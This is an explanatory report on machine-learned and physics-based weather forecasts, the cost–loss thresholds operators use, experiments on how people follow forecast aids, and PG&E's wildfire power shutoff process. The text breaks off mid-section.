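# Who decides when machine-learned weather forecasts drive power grids, ports and insurance

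## What machine-learned forecasts are and what a decision right is

A machine-learned weather model predicts the weather from patterns it has learned in past data. A physics-based model solves the equations of the atmosphere, and for decades public weather services built their forecasts on models of this kind alone. Since 2025 the main European and American forecasting centres have run both side by side, and companies sell further versions to businesses that depend on the weather. Electricity utilities rely on forecasts when they cut supply in dangerous wind or decide how many power stations to have ready for a cold night. Port authorities use them to decide when to close harbours, and insurers use them to decide when to stop selling policies as a storm approaches.

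Each of these actions requires people to choose the model, set the value at which the organisation acts, give the order, decide whether to depart from the forecast, and judge afterwards whether the decision was sound. These people often work for different organisations. When a utility cuts supply unnecessarily or a port closes too late, somebody who had no part in the decision may bear the loss. Working out who is responsible requires knowing what kind of forecast was used and which part of it a machine-learned model produced.

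### How the two kinds of model work

Physics-based and machine-learned forecasts both start from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, called an analysis. Forecasting centres make it by combining observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with an earlier short-range forecast. A physics-based model, which needs a supercomputer, divides the atmosphere into grid cells. It uses the equations of physics to compute how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture in each cell change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. A machine-learned model instead applies relationships among the variables that it learned from past weather, as Wallace Hogsett of the US National Hurricane Center explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

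The training data is mostly reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running one fixed physics-based system through decades of old observations. The standard reanalysis, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. According to Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, ECMWF trained its own machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, on ERA5 for 1979 to 2017 and on its daily operational analyses for 2016 to 2023. In training, a neural network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and computes the state a few hours later. ECMWF compares the result with the analysis for that later moment and adjusts the network's 229 million parameters to reduce the error. To forecast, ECMWF feeds in today's analysis, then repeatedly feeds the output back in as the next starting point. ECMWF reports that AIFS Single,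 which makes one forecast at a time, produces a 15-day forecast in minutes.

The machine-learned model therefore still depends on physics, because its training data came from a physics-based system and, in nearly all current models, so does the starting point of each forecast. ECMWF saw this dependence when it prepared a large upgrade of its physics-based system for 2026. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that temperature errors in the first version of AIFS rose by up to 20% in tests started from the new analysis, although AIFS itself had not changed. ECMWF had to train the second version further on samples of the new analysis to remove the added error.

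The error measure used in training matters as much as the data. The first machine-learned models were trained to minimise the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If a storm may pass either north or south of a port, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error blends the two outcomes and shows moderate wind in both places, which will not happen. Lang and Magnusson attribute the overly smooth maps of those early models to this.

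The remedy is to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts started or run slightly differently, and to train on a score for the whole set. AIFS ENS introduces random noise inside the network, so that each run gives a different but plausible future, and ECMWF trains it on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In the form that Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give for an ensemble, the score is

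average distance of the members from the outcome − ½ × average distance of the members from each other.

A lower score is better. Suppose the temperature reaches 41 °C. Two members at 36 and 40 °C miss by an average of 3 degrees, and subtracting half the 4-degree gap between them gives a score of 1. Two members both at 38 °C also miss by 3 degrees, but there is no gap to subtract, so they score 3. Over many cases, the score is best when the spread of the members matches the real uncertainty.

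An operator can read probabilities directly from such an ensemble. If 5 of 50 members put the temperature at a substation above 35 °C, the ensemble gives that event a 10% probability. That figure is reliable if the ensemble is well calibrated, meaning that events given 10% happen about one time in ten. An ensemble can be well calibrated for one quantity and poorly calibrated for another. Physics-based ensembles tend to have too little spread near the ground. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that for 2022 the spread of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for temperature over land was only 65 to 70% of what would match its errors at short range, and about 88% at five days. Lang and Magnusson found that AIFS ENS, by contrast, has too much spread for a range of variables higher in the atmosphere.

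### Three layers that people call "the AI forecast"

Few operators use a global model's output as it comes. A global model works on cells some 10 to 30 km wide, and a transmission line in a canyon or a crane on a quay has weather of its own. A second layer therefore corrects the global forecast for local conditions, using the record of how earlier forecasts compared with what local weather stations or detailed analyses showed. Meteorologists call this post-processing, and the basic version is simple enough to write down. Wessel and colleagues fitted, separately for each grid cell, a bell curve whose centre is

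μ = a + b·m + a seasonal term

and whose variance is

σ² = γ + δ·s²

where m is the ensemble's mean and s² its variance. The coefficients a and b remove a habitual bias (a valley that always turns out colder than forecast, say), while γ and δ widen or narrow the spread. This is learning from past data too, though of a modest kind that weather services used long before neural networks reached forecasting.

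The third layer is an impact model, which uses the weather forecast to estimate consequences such as customers without power, electricity demand, ignitions and insured damage. Its suppliers are often from outside meteorology. In the Met Office's *'AI enables collaboration at a deeper level'*, Charles Kennelly of the mapping-software company Esri UK describes his firm's role as turning forecasts into what utilities, transport and infrastructure companies need. Vendors also expect most of the tailoring to happen after the global model has run. On a panel that Latitude Media published, Mike Pritchard of the chip maker Nvidia called it a "fool's errand" to tune a global model rigidly for one region and one measure, because a region's weather several days ahead can come from anywhere in the world. A company can instead tune the step that turns a coarse forecast into a more detailed one.

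A utility that acted on "the AI forecast" may have read wind speeds from a machine-learned global model, applied a learned correction to a physics-based forecast, or fed a physics-based forecast into a machine-learned model of outages. In the last case, no part of the weather forecast was machine-learned. The difference matters after a failure because a missed storm, a bad correction for one valley and a wrong estimate of how many poles will fall have different causes and usually different suppliers.

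### Which public agencies run machine-learned models

ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS Single went into operation at the end of February 2025 and AIFS ENS, which produces 51 forecasts per run, on 1 July 2025, both alongside its physics-based system. In its *Confirmation*, ECMWF scheduled version 2 of both for the morning run of 12 May 2026, the same day as the upgrade of the physics-based system, and warned users that the changes could "critically impact your processing chains". Slides from ECMWF (2026) list version 2 as operational from 12 May. An operator who subscribes to such a feed therefore gets a new model on a date the agency picks.

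In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent of the National Weather Service, launched a suite of weather models on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). AIGFS makes a single forecast, AIGEFS makes an ensemble of 31 forecasts, and HGEFS combines that ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one. NOAA's *Change Log* records that AIGFS is a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast with further training on NOAA's data. The National Weather Service put version 1.1 of AIGFS into service on 27 July 2026, according to its *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

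NOAA's statements about the skill of AIGEFS vary. The launch announcement, in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, described it as comparable to the physics-based ensemble, while NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports an extra day of useful forecast. Neither agency has switched off its physics-based models.

### How the models perform on extremes

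Operators act mainly on extreme weather. A utility does not cut power for an ordinary breeze, and a port loses money every hour it is shut. The scores that earned machine-learned models their reputation are averages over all days, so rare events barely affect them. A model built from past data can also be expected to be weakest on extremes, because the most damaging event may have no counterpart in the data.

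Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early machine-learned model. They deleted every moment between 1979 and 2015 when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 and above, and trained the model from scratch on the rest. As controls, they trained one set of models on all the data and another after deleting the same amount at random. They then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class. Both sets of controls did fairly well. In forecasts from the models trained without strong storms, central pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while a Category 5 storm has a pressure under 970. When these forecasts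 started from a storm that was already strong, they showed it weakening.

The models trained without strong storms scored as well as the others on ordinary global weather, so people relying on them would not have found the fault from the usual scores. Their forecasts also looked normal, and for Hurricane Lee in 2023 they showed a plausible but moderate storm. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the models showed some skill there, evidently because the training data still included similar storms elsewhere.

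Deleting storms is an artificial test. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead tested forecasts of records that were actually broken. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and collected every later value that broke one of these records. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind records, many of them in neighbouring cells during the same event. They compared three machine-learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The machine-learned models mostly had smaller errors over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every forecast range. The machine-learned models predicted too few records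 and made them too mild, and the shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang likened this pattern to "an implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*.

Two preprints of October 2026, not yet peer-reviewed, dispute what this proves. They object that squared error leads all three machine-learned models in the comparison to make a single forecast that approximates the average of the possible futures, and an average is milder than the extremes that go into it. HRES forecasts one physically complete future, which may hit an extreme or overshoot it. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that even a perfect forecast of the average will be too mild on days selected because they turned out extreme, and that the error grows as the selected days become more extreme. Zhang and colleagues had recognized part of this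 problem and repeated the test on cases selected because both forecasts predicted a record. HRES still did better. They did not test machine-learned ensembles, though they expected them to share the weakness.

Wessel and colleagues ran that test for heat in 2022, at ranges of up to five days. They set two machine-learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and after the statistical correction described above. The most telling figure is the share of record temperatures that lay above every member of the ensemble, so that the forecast gave them no chance at all:

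| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in score for predicting records, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

During the European heatwave of July 2022, London was hotter than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead. Correcting the ensemble with a regression that needs little computing removed most of the outright misses without any machine-learned global model, but the corrected ensemble then forecast records too often.

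Those figures treat a gridded analysis as the truth. Against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, the machine-learned ensembles still did better than the physics-based one, but by a smaller margin. 50 to 52% of station records lay above every member of the machine-learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based one. An operator's equipment stands at a point, like a station, so the station comparison is more relevant. These station forecasts had no local correction, so the results also show how much error the local correction would have to remove.

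Van Velthoven and colleagues also covered cold and wind, testing four machine-learned ensembles at ranges of two to ten days on a much coarser grid. Two days ahead, these ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on the record-breaking part of the distribution for heat, and 34 to 41% better for cold. Their lead in heat grew at thresholds well beyond the old record, but only 28 real cases remained at the furthest threshold. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in heat at the record threshold came from assigning less probability to a record on days when none was broken. Fewer false alarms are useful to a utility, but they don't mean that the model catches more disasters.

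For wind records, by contrast, three of the four ensembles beat the physics-based one at two days, by 16 to 19%, and the fourth did 29% worse. At ten days, two of those three had lost their lead for winds beyond the old record. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single forecasts of 2020, the ranking for temperature depended on which dataset they treated as the truth, but HRES still had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever dataset they used. In ECMWF's own checks against ground stations, Lang and Magnusson also found the physics-based ensemble better for wind near the surface. They report that both ensembles forecast too little rain for the Alpine storm of April 2025, when up to 446 mm fell in a day, and that AIFS ENS underestimated the rain more, probably because of its coarser grid.

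The claim that machine-learned models cannot forecast beyond their records is thus much weaker for ensemble forecasts of temperature. It still holds for single forecasts from models trained on squared error. The evidence is mixed for wind, which brings down power lines and stops cranes, and the October studies did not examine gusts.

### The five decision rights

A decision right is recognised authority to do one of five things with a forecast. At an imaginary container terminal on a windy coast, each right belongs to a different party.

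1. To choose the model. The terminal's weather contractor decides whether the wind forecast comes from a physics-based ensemble, a machine-learned one or a blend.
2. To set the threshold, meaning the forecast value or probability at which an action is considered or taken. The terminal's insurer has written into the policy that cranes stop when the chance of gusts above 25 metres per second reaches 20%. (Whether 20% is sensible depends on what stopping costs and what it saves.)
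3. To order the action. The terminal's duty manager tells the crews to come down.
4. To override the forecast. The harbour master, who works for the port authority, may halt the cranes at a forecast of 10% because the sky looks wrong.
5. To review the decision afterwards. The state safety regulator examines the records and rules on whether the stop was justified.

One company often holds several of these rights, and sometimes it is unclear who holds one of them. The rights also affect each other. If the contractor changes the model and the insurer leaves the threshold alone, an operator may start to act more often without anyone having decided that it should. Wessel and colleagues found that, three days ahead, record heat occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physics-based ensemble indicated and 0.72 times as often as the corrected one did. Switching from the raw to the corrected ensemble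 would therefore roughly double the average stated probability of a record, with no change in the weather, and an operator with a fixed probability threshold would act more often.

The right to override is of little use to someone who has no independent reason to doubt the forecast. The handicapped models of Sun and colleagues gave no warning of their error, and Hogsett concedes that researchers are still studying why a machine-learned model produces a given answer. Consulting a second machine-learned model may not help much, since Zhang and colleagues found that such models tend to go wrong on the same events. A physics-based forecast is a better check because, as Hogsett points out, it makes different types of error from a machine-learned one.

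Reviewing a forecast requires an agreed record of what the weather was. Since June 2026, the National Weather Service has published ongoing checks of NOAA's machine-learned models, which outsiders can use in their reviews (*Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*, 2026). But for 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, and only 317,268 were in both. Whether a forecast missed a record may therefore depend on the dataset, so whoever chooses the dataset holds part of the right to review.

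## How likely must the weather be before an operator acts?

An operator pays for protection whether or not the bad weather comes, so it has to decide how likely that weather must be before the protection is worth paying for. Meteorologists' standard method for calculating this threshold is the cost–loss model, which dates from the 1920s.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose that protection costs C and would prevent a loss L. An operator who acts pays C every time. An operator who does nothing pays L when the event happens and nothing when it does not, which over many occasions with the same probability p comes to p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

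C < p × L, or equivalently p > C/L.

The best threshold is thus the cost–loss ratio. The few ratios researchers have estimated are low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

With ratios like these, an operator who follows the rule will often act against weather that doesn't arrive. On days when the probability is exactly 10%, nine out of ten protective actions prove unnecessary, but an operator with a threshold just below 10% is still right to take them. A reviewer who treats every false alarm as a mistake would penalise the cheapest policy.

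### Whose costs count

The rule does not specify which costs belong in C or whose losses belong in L. In an invented example, a power shutoff costs the utility $1m in lost revenue and crew time, and costs its customers $19m in spoiled food, closed businesses and other losses. The shutoff would prevent a fire that has a forecast probability of 3% and would do $200m of damage, so the expected fire damage is $6m.

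| What the decision-maker counts | Cost of shutoff | Loss prevented | Threshold | Decision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's costs and all fire damage | $1m | $200m | 0.5% | Cut power |
| Everyone's costs and all fire damage | $20m | $200m | 10% | Leave it on |
| The utility's costs and the $20m of damage it would have to pay for | $1m | $20m | 5% | Leave it on |

All three decision-makers accept the same forecast. A better weather model might move the probability from 3% to 4% or 2% without changing any of their decisions, but including customers' costs changes the threshold by a factor of twenty. Whoever decides which costs count therefore largely decides the action. The last row also shows that a utility that counts only its own costs will not always cut power too readily, because limited liability for fires reduces its incentive to do so.

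The 3% is the probability of a fire that the shutoff would prevent, not the probability of dangerous wind. A weather model might give the wind a 30% chance, and an impact model might give such wind a 10% chance of leading to a fire. Doubling either estimate would have the same effect on the decision.

Who does this accounting varies. In California, the utility PG&E compares the risk of fire with the risk of the shutoff itself, while the parties to a catastrophe bond fix the trigger in a contract. Researchers who model shutoffs also have to choose which losses to count. In *Optimally Scheduling Public Safety Power Shutoffs*, Lesage-Landry, Pellerin and colleagues (2023) count the utility's lost revenue on each day without power, plus the cost of crews to switch the lines off and inspect them before restoring power. In one version of their model, a budget fixed beforehand covers customers'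 losses from a planned number of shutoffs. Customers' losses then affect the daily choice only through a penalty for each shutoff beyond that number. The threshold on a given day depends on how many planned shutoffs and how many days remain, so two utilities with identical weather and equipment could decide differently.

According to Piansky, Molzahn and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data*, many utilities switch off any power line whose risk value exceeds a set level, however much demand the line serves. They compared this practice with an optimisation that chooses which lines to switch off so that the least demand goes unserved. On a synthetic grid that follows the real routes of California's transmission lines, the optimisation left about 80% less demand unserved for the same total fire risk. The reduction may differ on a real grid,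 because the study's fixed threshold switched off 10 to 100 times more lines than utilities have in practice.

The risk value in that study comes from a daily map of how readily a large fire could spread. It isn't a probability, so an operator can't compare it directly with C/L. It also depends on how the analyst combines the map squares that a power line crosses. In one of the study's illustrations, a line with a long stretch of high danger ranks first by average risk, but a longer line through mostly moderate country ranks first by total risk. An engineer who chooses between average and total risk therefore helps set the threshold, perhaps without knowing it.

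### When the assumptions fail

The simple rule assumes that protection works fully, that the operator knows the costs, and that there is only one chance to decide.

If an action would prevent only part of the loss, its cost should be divided by that part alone. Suppose the shutoff in the example would prevent only half of the $200m of damage, because the fire might also start in some other way. The two thresholds based on all fire damage then double, from 0.5% to 1% and from 10% to 20%. An operator who overestimates how well the protection works will act too often.

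The costs are often uncertain or secret. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, looked for weather-dependent decisions whose costs someone had written as an explicit function, and found none. They suggest that such figures may be commercially or politically sensitive. In the shutoff example, if the customers' losses could be from $9m to $39m, the threshold counting all costs lies between 5% and 20%, and a forecast probability within that range doesn't settle whether to cut the power.

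Minimising the average expense is also the wrong aim for a company that a single large loss could ruin. Such a company will reasonably pay for protection even when the probability of damaging weather is below C/L. Richardson describes a way to find its threshold without putting a monetary value on every consequence. The decision-maker compares the certain cost of acting with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and names the probability of the worst outcome at which the two options seem equally bad.

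The third assumption fails whenever another forecast will arrive before the deadline. In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) extended the cost–loss model to the choice between acting now and waiting. In another invented example, a shutoff arranged today costs $20m in total, one arranged tomorrow costs $24m because of the short notice, and the fire would still do $200m of damage. Today's probability is 12%, so an operator following the simple rule would act at once.

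Suppose tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to be 2% or 22%. At 2%, the operator leaves the power on and faces an expected loss of $4m. At 22%, the operator cuts the power for $24m. Waiting therefore costs $14m on average, less than the $20m cost of acting today. But if tomorrow's forecast can only move to 10% or 14%, waiting costs $22m on average, and the operator should act now. Today's probability is 12% in both cases, so the choice between acting and waiting also depends on how far the forecast is likely to move.

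The operator thus needs "probabilities of probabilities", as Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021) call them in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*. When they tested their decision procedure on real temperature forecasts, it led to better decisions than three simpler schemes in most settings. In a conference abstract of the same title, Messorri, Jewson and Scher (2022) argue that forecast providers should consider publishing how much their forecasts tend to change. If an agency or vendor withholds this information, its users have to guess whether waiting is worthwhile.

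### What a badly calibrated forecast costs

The rule also assumes that the forecast probability is accurate. Suppose two fire forecasts had the same faults as the raw and corrected heat forecasts that Wessel and colleagues examined. At every probability, fires would then happen 1.48 times as often as the first forecast indicates and 0.72 times as often as the second indicates. The operator counts all costs and acts when the forecast probability is above 10%.

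When the first forecast gives a probability of 8%, the actual probability is 11.8%. The operator leaves the power on and faces an expected fire loss of $23.7m, when a shutoff would have cost $20m. When the second forecast gives 12%, the actual probability is 8.6%, so the operator spends $20m to avoid an expected loss of $17.3m. Although the operator applies the rule correctly both times, the expected cost is $3.7m higher than necessary in the first case and $2.7m higher in the second.

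Richardson's remedy is to relabel the probabilities using the record of past forecasts. The operator could equally move the threshold, to 6.8% for the first forecast and 13.9% for the second. Somebody has to redo either correction when the model changes, which requires a record of the new model's forecasts.

Low thresholds are also hard to apply with a small ensemble. An ensemble of 50 members gives probabilities in steps of 2%, so it cannot distinguish 0.5% from zero by counting members. If the true chance of a fire is 1%, and each member has an independent 1% chance of showing the conditions for it, there is a 60% chance that no member does (0.99⁵⁰). A utility that cuts power at a threshold of 0.5% would then leave it on, even though the true chance is above the threshold. Richardson reports from an idealised study that ensembles of several hundred members may benefit users with low cost–loss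 ratios when events are rare.

Machine-learned models can produce large ensembles with little computing power, but ensemble size is only part of the difficulty. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that, in tests, a machine-learned model's forecasts of rain and wind speed had little economic value for users with ratios below 0.01. The utility in the example that counts only its own costs falls in this range, with a ratio of 0.005.

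### The value of a forecast to a particular user

Relative economic value is a score that compares forecasts for a user with a given cost–loss ratio. It is defined as

V = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E*)

where E is the user's average expense when acting on the forecast and E* is the expense with a perfect forecast. E₀ is the expense with no forecast, when the user knows only how often the event happens and picks the cheaper of always protecting and never protecting. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that saves the user nothing scores 0.

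In the shutoff example, suppose a fire would break out on 20 of 1,000 days in the fire season. A warning service calls for shutoffs on 60 days, including 15 of those 20.

Without a forecast, the cheaper policy for someone who counts all costs is never to cut the power, which results in $4,000m of fire damage. With a perfect forecast, 20 shutoffs would be enough, at a cost of $400m. Following the warnings costs $1,200m for 60 shutoffs and $1,000m for the five missed fires, for a total of $2,200m. The score is the saving from the warnings divided by the saving from a perfect forecast, or (4,000 − 2,200) / (4,000 − 400) = 0.5.

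For someone who counts only the utility's share of the shutoff costs, cutting power every day costs $1,000m, which is less than never cutting it. A perfect forecast would reduce the cost to $20m. Following the same warnings costs $1,060m, of which $60m is for shutoffs and $1,000m is for missed fires, so the score is about −0.06. This user would save money by ignoring the warnings and cutting power every day of the season.

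A probability forecast serves more users than a yes-or-no warning because each user can choose a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that, one day ahead, a machine-learned system's single forecast had positive value only for cost–loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while its ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.89. The advantage matters most to users with low ratios. When researchers at Google DeepMind measured the value of their machine-learned ensemble in *GenCast* (2023), they concentrated on ratios from about 0.01 to 0.2, which they considered more typical for severe weather. For wind near the ground, though, both the single forecast and the ensemble in the 2026 study had little value, and none after the first few days.

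Overall accuracy scores can hide these differences. The Brier skill score, a common measure for probability forecasts, equals the overall value to a set of users whose cost–loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In Richardson's example, ECMWF forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, made five days ahead, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06. Yet their value reached about 0.6 for the users they suited best, those with very low ratios. Someone choosing a model by its Brier score might have rejected a forecast that was useful to most of the operators who needed it.

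Raeth and Ludwig tested whether better weather forecasts lead to better decisions. They compared ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learned ensemble, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on three tasks in Europe: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and promising in advance how much power an offshore wind farm will deliver. For each task they assumed plausible costs, varied them to represent different users, and had every user choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The model that did better on the usual forecast scores did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the two models could change even between similar tasks. They also measured the gap between the cost a user would expect from the forecast and the cost the user then incurred, which relative economic value does not measure. The study shows that a company with the right to choose its model needs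 to know its own costs to choose well. It cannot show which model a real wind farm should buy, because the costs were hypothetical.

Published values are also often too optimistic. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), for instance, reports the highest value that any tested threshold achieved at each cost–loss ratio, whereas an operator has to fix the threshold before the season starts. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, warns that the value obtained in practice may be lower if conditions change or if the past record was too short to find the best threshold.

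### How people decide when they have a probability or a recommendation

So far this section has assumed that the operator applies the rule faithfully. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested whether people do so in a series of experiments, reported in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012) and at greater length in LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Psychology students at the University of Washington each played the manager of a road-maintenance company over 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so the best threshold for salting was a 17% chance of freezing. Students who did well earned a few real dollars.

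In the first experiment, all 304 students saw the forecast temperature. One group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, another saw it as a number of days out of 100, and another saw a recommendation from a computer aid that applied the 17% rule without error. The control group saw only the temperature. LeClerc compared the groups among the 150 students who had received the more accurate forecasts first. Students who saw the percentage fell short of the best possible decisions by an average of $223 a night, compared with $330 for the control group, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Students who saw the recommendation fell short by $293, which was not statistically distinguishable from the control group's result. On average, they followed the aid for three nights and then abandoned it.

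The aid was right to recommend salting so often, but nearly 60% of its recommendations were false alarms. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained the arithmetic to one group and the long-run benefit to another. Neither explanation raised trust or significantly improved the average quality of decisions. A third experiment, with 178 students, tested showing the recommendation and the probability together. Students shown the probability had expected costs $87 a night lower than the control group's, a difference of about one standard deviation.

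Probabilities did not always help. In the first experiment, when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the percentage wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% in the control group. They evidently thought a chance of about one in five was too small to justify the cost of salting. Utilities and ports could have the same problem, since their thresholds for acting may be even lower.

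Students who began with forecasts whose errors were twice as large also trusted the accurate forecasts less when they later received them. They rated their trust at 2.36 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.86 for students who had seen the accurate forecasts first. Among those who began with the less accurate forecasts, it no longer made a significant difference whether they saw a probability, a recommendation or neither. Psychologists call the tendency to abandon a useful algorithm after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion". An organisation that introduces a new model just before a run of poor forecasts may meet the same reaction.

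LeClerc then tested false alarms directly with 388 students, in an experiment published in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). The penalty was $5,000, which raised the best threshold for salting to 20%. The aid recommended salting at a different probability for each group, and half of the students with the aid also saw the probability.

| Aid recommends salting at | Share of recommendations that were false alarms | Trust, on a scale of 1 to 6 | Final balance if the student always obeyed | Expected cost per night, recommendation only | Expected cost per night, with probability |
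|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | $14,000 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% (best) | 64% | 2.63 | $15,000 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | $10,000 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | $0 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms did not significantly improve students' decisions or their compliance. Showing the probability alongside the advice at the 20% threshold saved them $59 a night, about 0.9 standard deviations, and made them more likely to follow the advice. Trust was a poor guide to the aid's quality, since students trusted it slightly more at a 40% threshold than at the best one, although following its advice at 40% would have left them with nothing.

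The experiment also shows signs of over-reliance on advice. Students who saw the probability along with the advice followed advice based on a 30% threshold, which was too high for their costs, about as readily as advice based on the correct 20% threshold. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, could take this form in a company that buys a warning service with a threshold set for someone else's costs. But the experiment was not designed to detect this bias, and the students largely ignored advice based on a 40% threshold.

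False alarms have had mixed effects outside the laboratory. LeClerc cites studies in which drivers complied less with warning systems that gave more false alarms. LeClerc also cites an analysis of hurricane evacuees in which most of those who had left unnecessarily were willing to leave again.

None of the road-salting experiments tested professional road managers, grid operators or harbour masters. Professionals know their equipment and may judge a 20% chance better than a first-year student. But they get much less practice with a given threshold. The students learned the outcome of each decision immediately and then made another, while a port may face one hurricane in several years. Students who ignored the aid also risked only a small prize, but a duty manager who departs from a recommendation may have to justify it to an employer, an insurer or a court.

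## Cutting power to prevent wildfires in California

Strong wind can push branches onto power lines or bring the lines down, and in dry areas the sparks can start a fire that spreads faster than people can leave. California's utilities therefore cut power to some lines before dangerous wind arrives. Customers may go without electricity for a day or more, and if the lines are undamaged afterward, nobody can show that the shutoff prevented anything. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, calls shutoffs a measure of last resort in its *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Pre-Season Report* (2026).

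On 20 January 2025, PG&E cut power to 583 customers in Kern County, in the south of its territory. The shutoff was small, but PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2025) gives the forecasts, model results and measured winds for every line involved. Of those customers, 573 were on a local distribution circuit called Tejon 1102, five were on another called Lamont 1104, and five took power directly from high-voltage transmission lines. Neither distribution circuit reached PG&E's main numerical threshold, so the case shows what else PG&E considers when deciding to cut power.

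### From a weather forecast to a list of lines

PG&E starts with its own version of the physics-based Weather Research and Forecasting model. According to PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Annex to the Company Emergency Response Plan* (2024), the model divides the map into squares of 2 by 2 km and forecasts up to 129 hours ahead. The company runs its fire models on the output twice a day. Its meteorologists also consult American, European and Canadian weather models and National Weather Service warnings.

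The wind forecasts PG&E reported for the January lines were therefore physics-based, with machine learning used only in later steps. This had changed slightly by June 2026. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2026), on a shutoff that month, lists machine-learned forecasts of wind speed at individual weather stations among the factors its meteorologists consider.

**Minimum fire conditions.** PG&E first rules out places that are not windy and dry enough for a dangerous fire. Under the rules it used in June 2026, a place stays under consideration only if the forecast shows sustained wind above 19 mph and relative humidity below 30%. The moisture content of dead wood must be below 9% for thin pieces and 12% for thicker ones, and a satellite measure of how green the vegetation is must be below 0.36. Besides meeting these fixed limits on weather and vegetation, the place must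 have a Fire Potential Index, described next, above 0.20.

The **Fire Potential Index** is the probability that a fire, once started, becomes large or catastrophic. It depends on the weather, the moisture and type of the vegetation, and the terrain. PG&E calibrated it on about 30 years of reconstructed weather and the record of fires in its territory. In its slides, PG&E presents the index as part of its machine-learned system.

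**Ignition model.** PG&E estimates the chance that its equipment starts a fire with two machine-learned models, one for power failures and one for the fires that follow from them:

P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage).

In the 2026 version, PG&E trained the first model on records of whether each location had an unplanned outage in each hour since 2008. The records include more than 650,000 outages. The model's inputs include wind speed, turbulence, the height of nearby trees, the age of the poles and the location's history of failures. PG&E trained the second model on records of whether each outage since 2015 started a fire. Its inputs include how dry the vegetation is and whether PG&E had set the line to switch off quickly after a fault.

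**Catastrophic fire probability.** PG&E multiplies the two results and scales them up:

score = 1,000 × P(ignition) × P(catastrophic fire, given an ignition).

In January 2025 the threshold for considering a shutoff was 7. Taken literally, that is a 7 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic fire in one square of the map during one hour.

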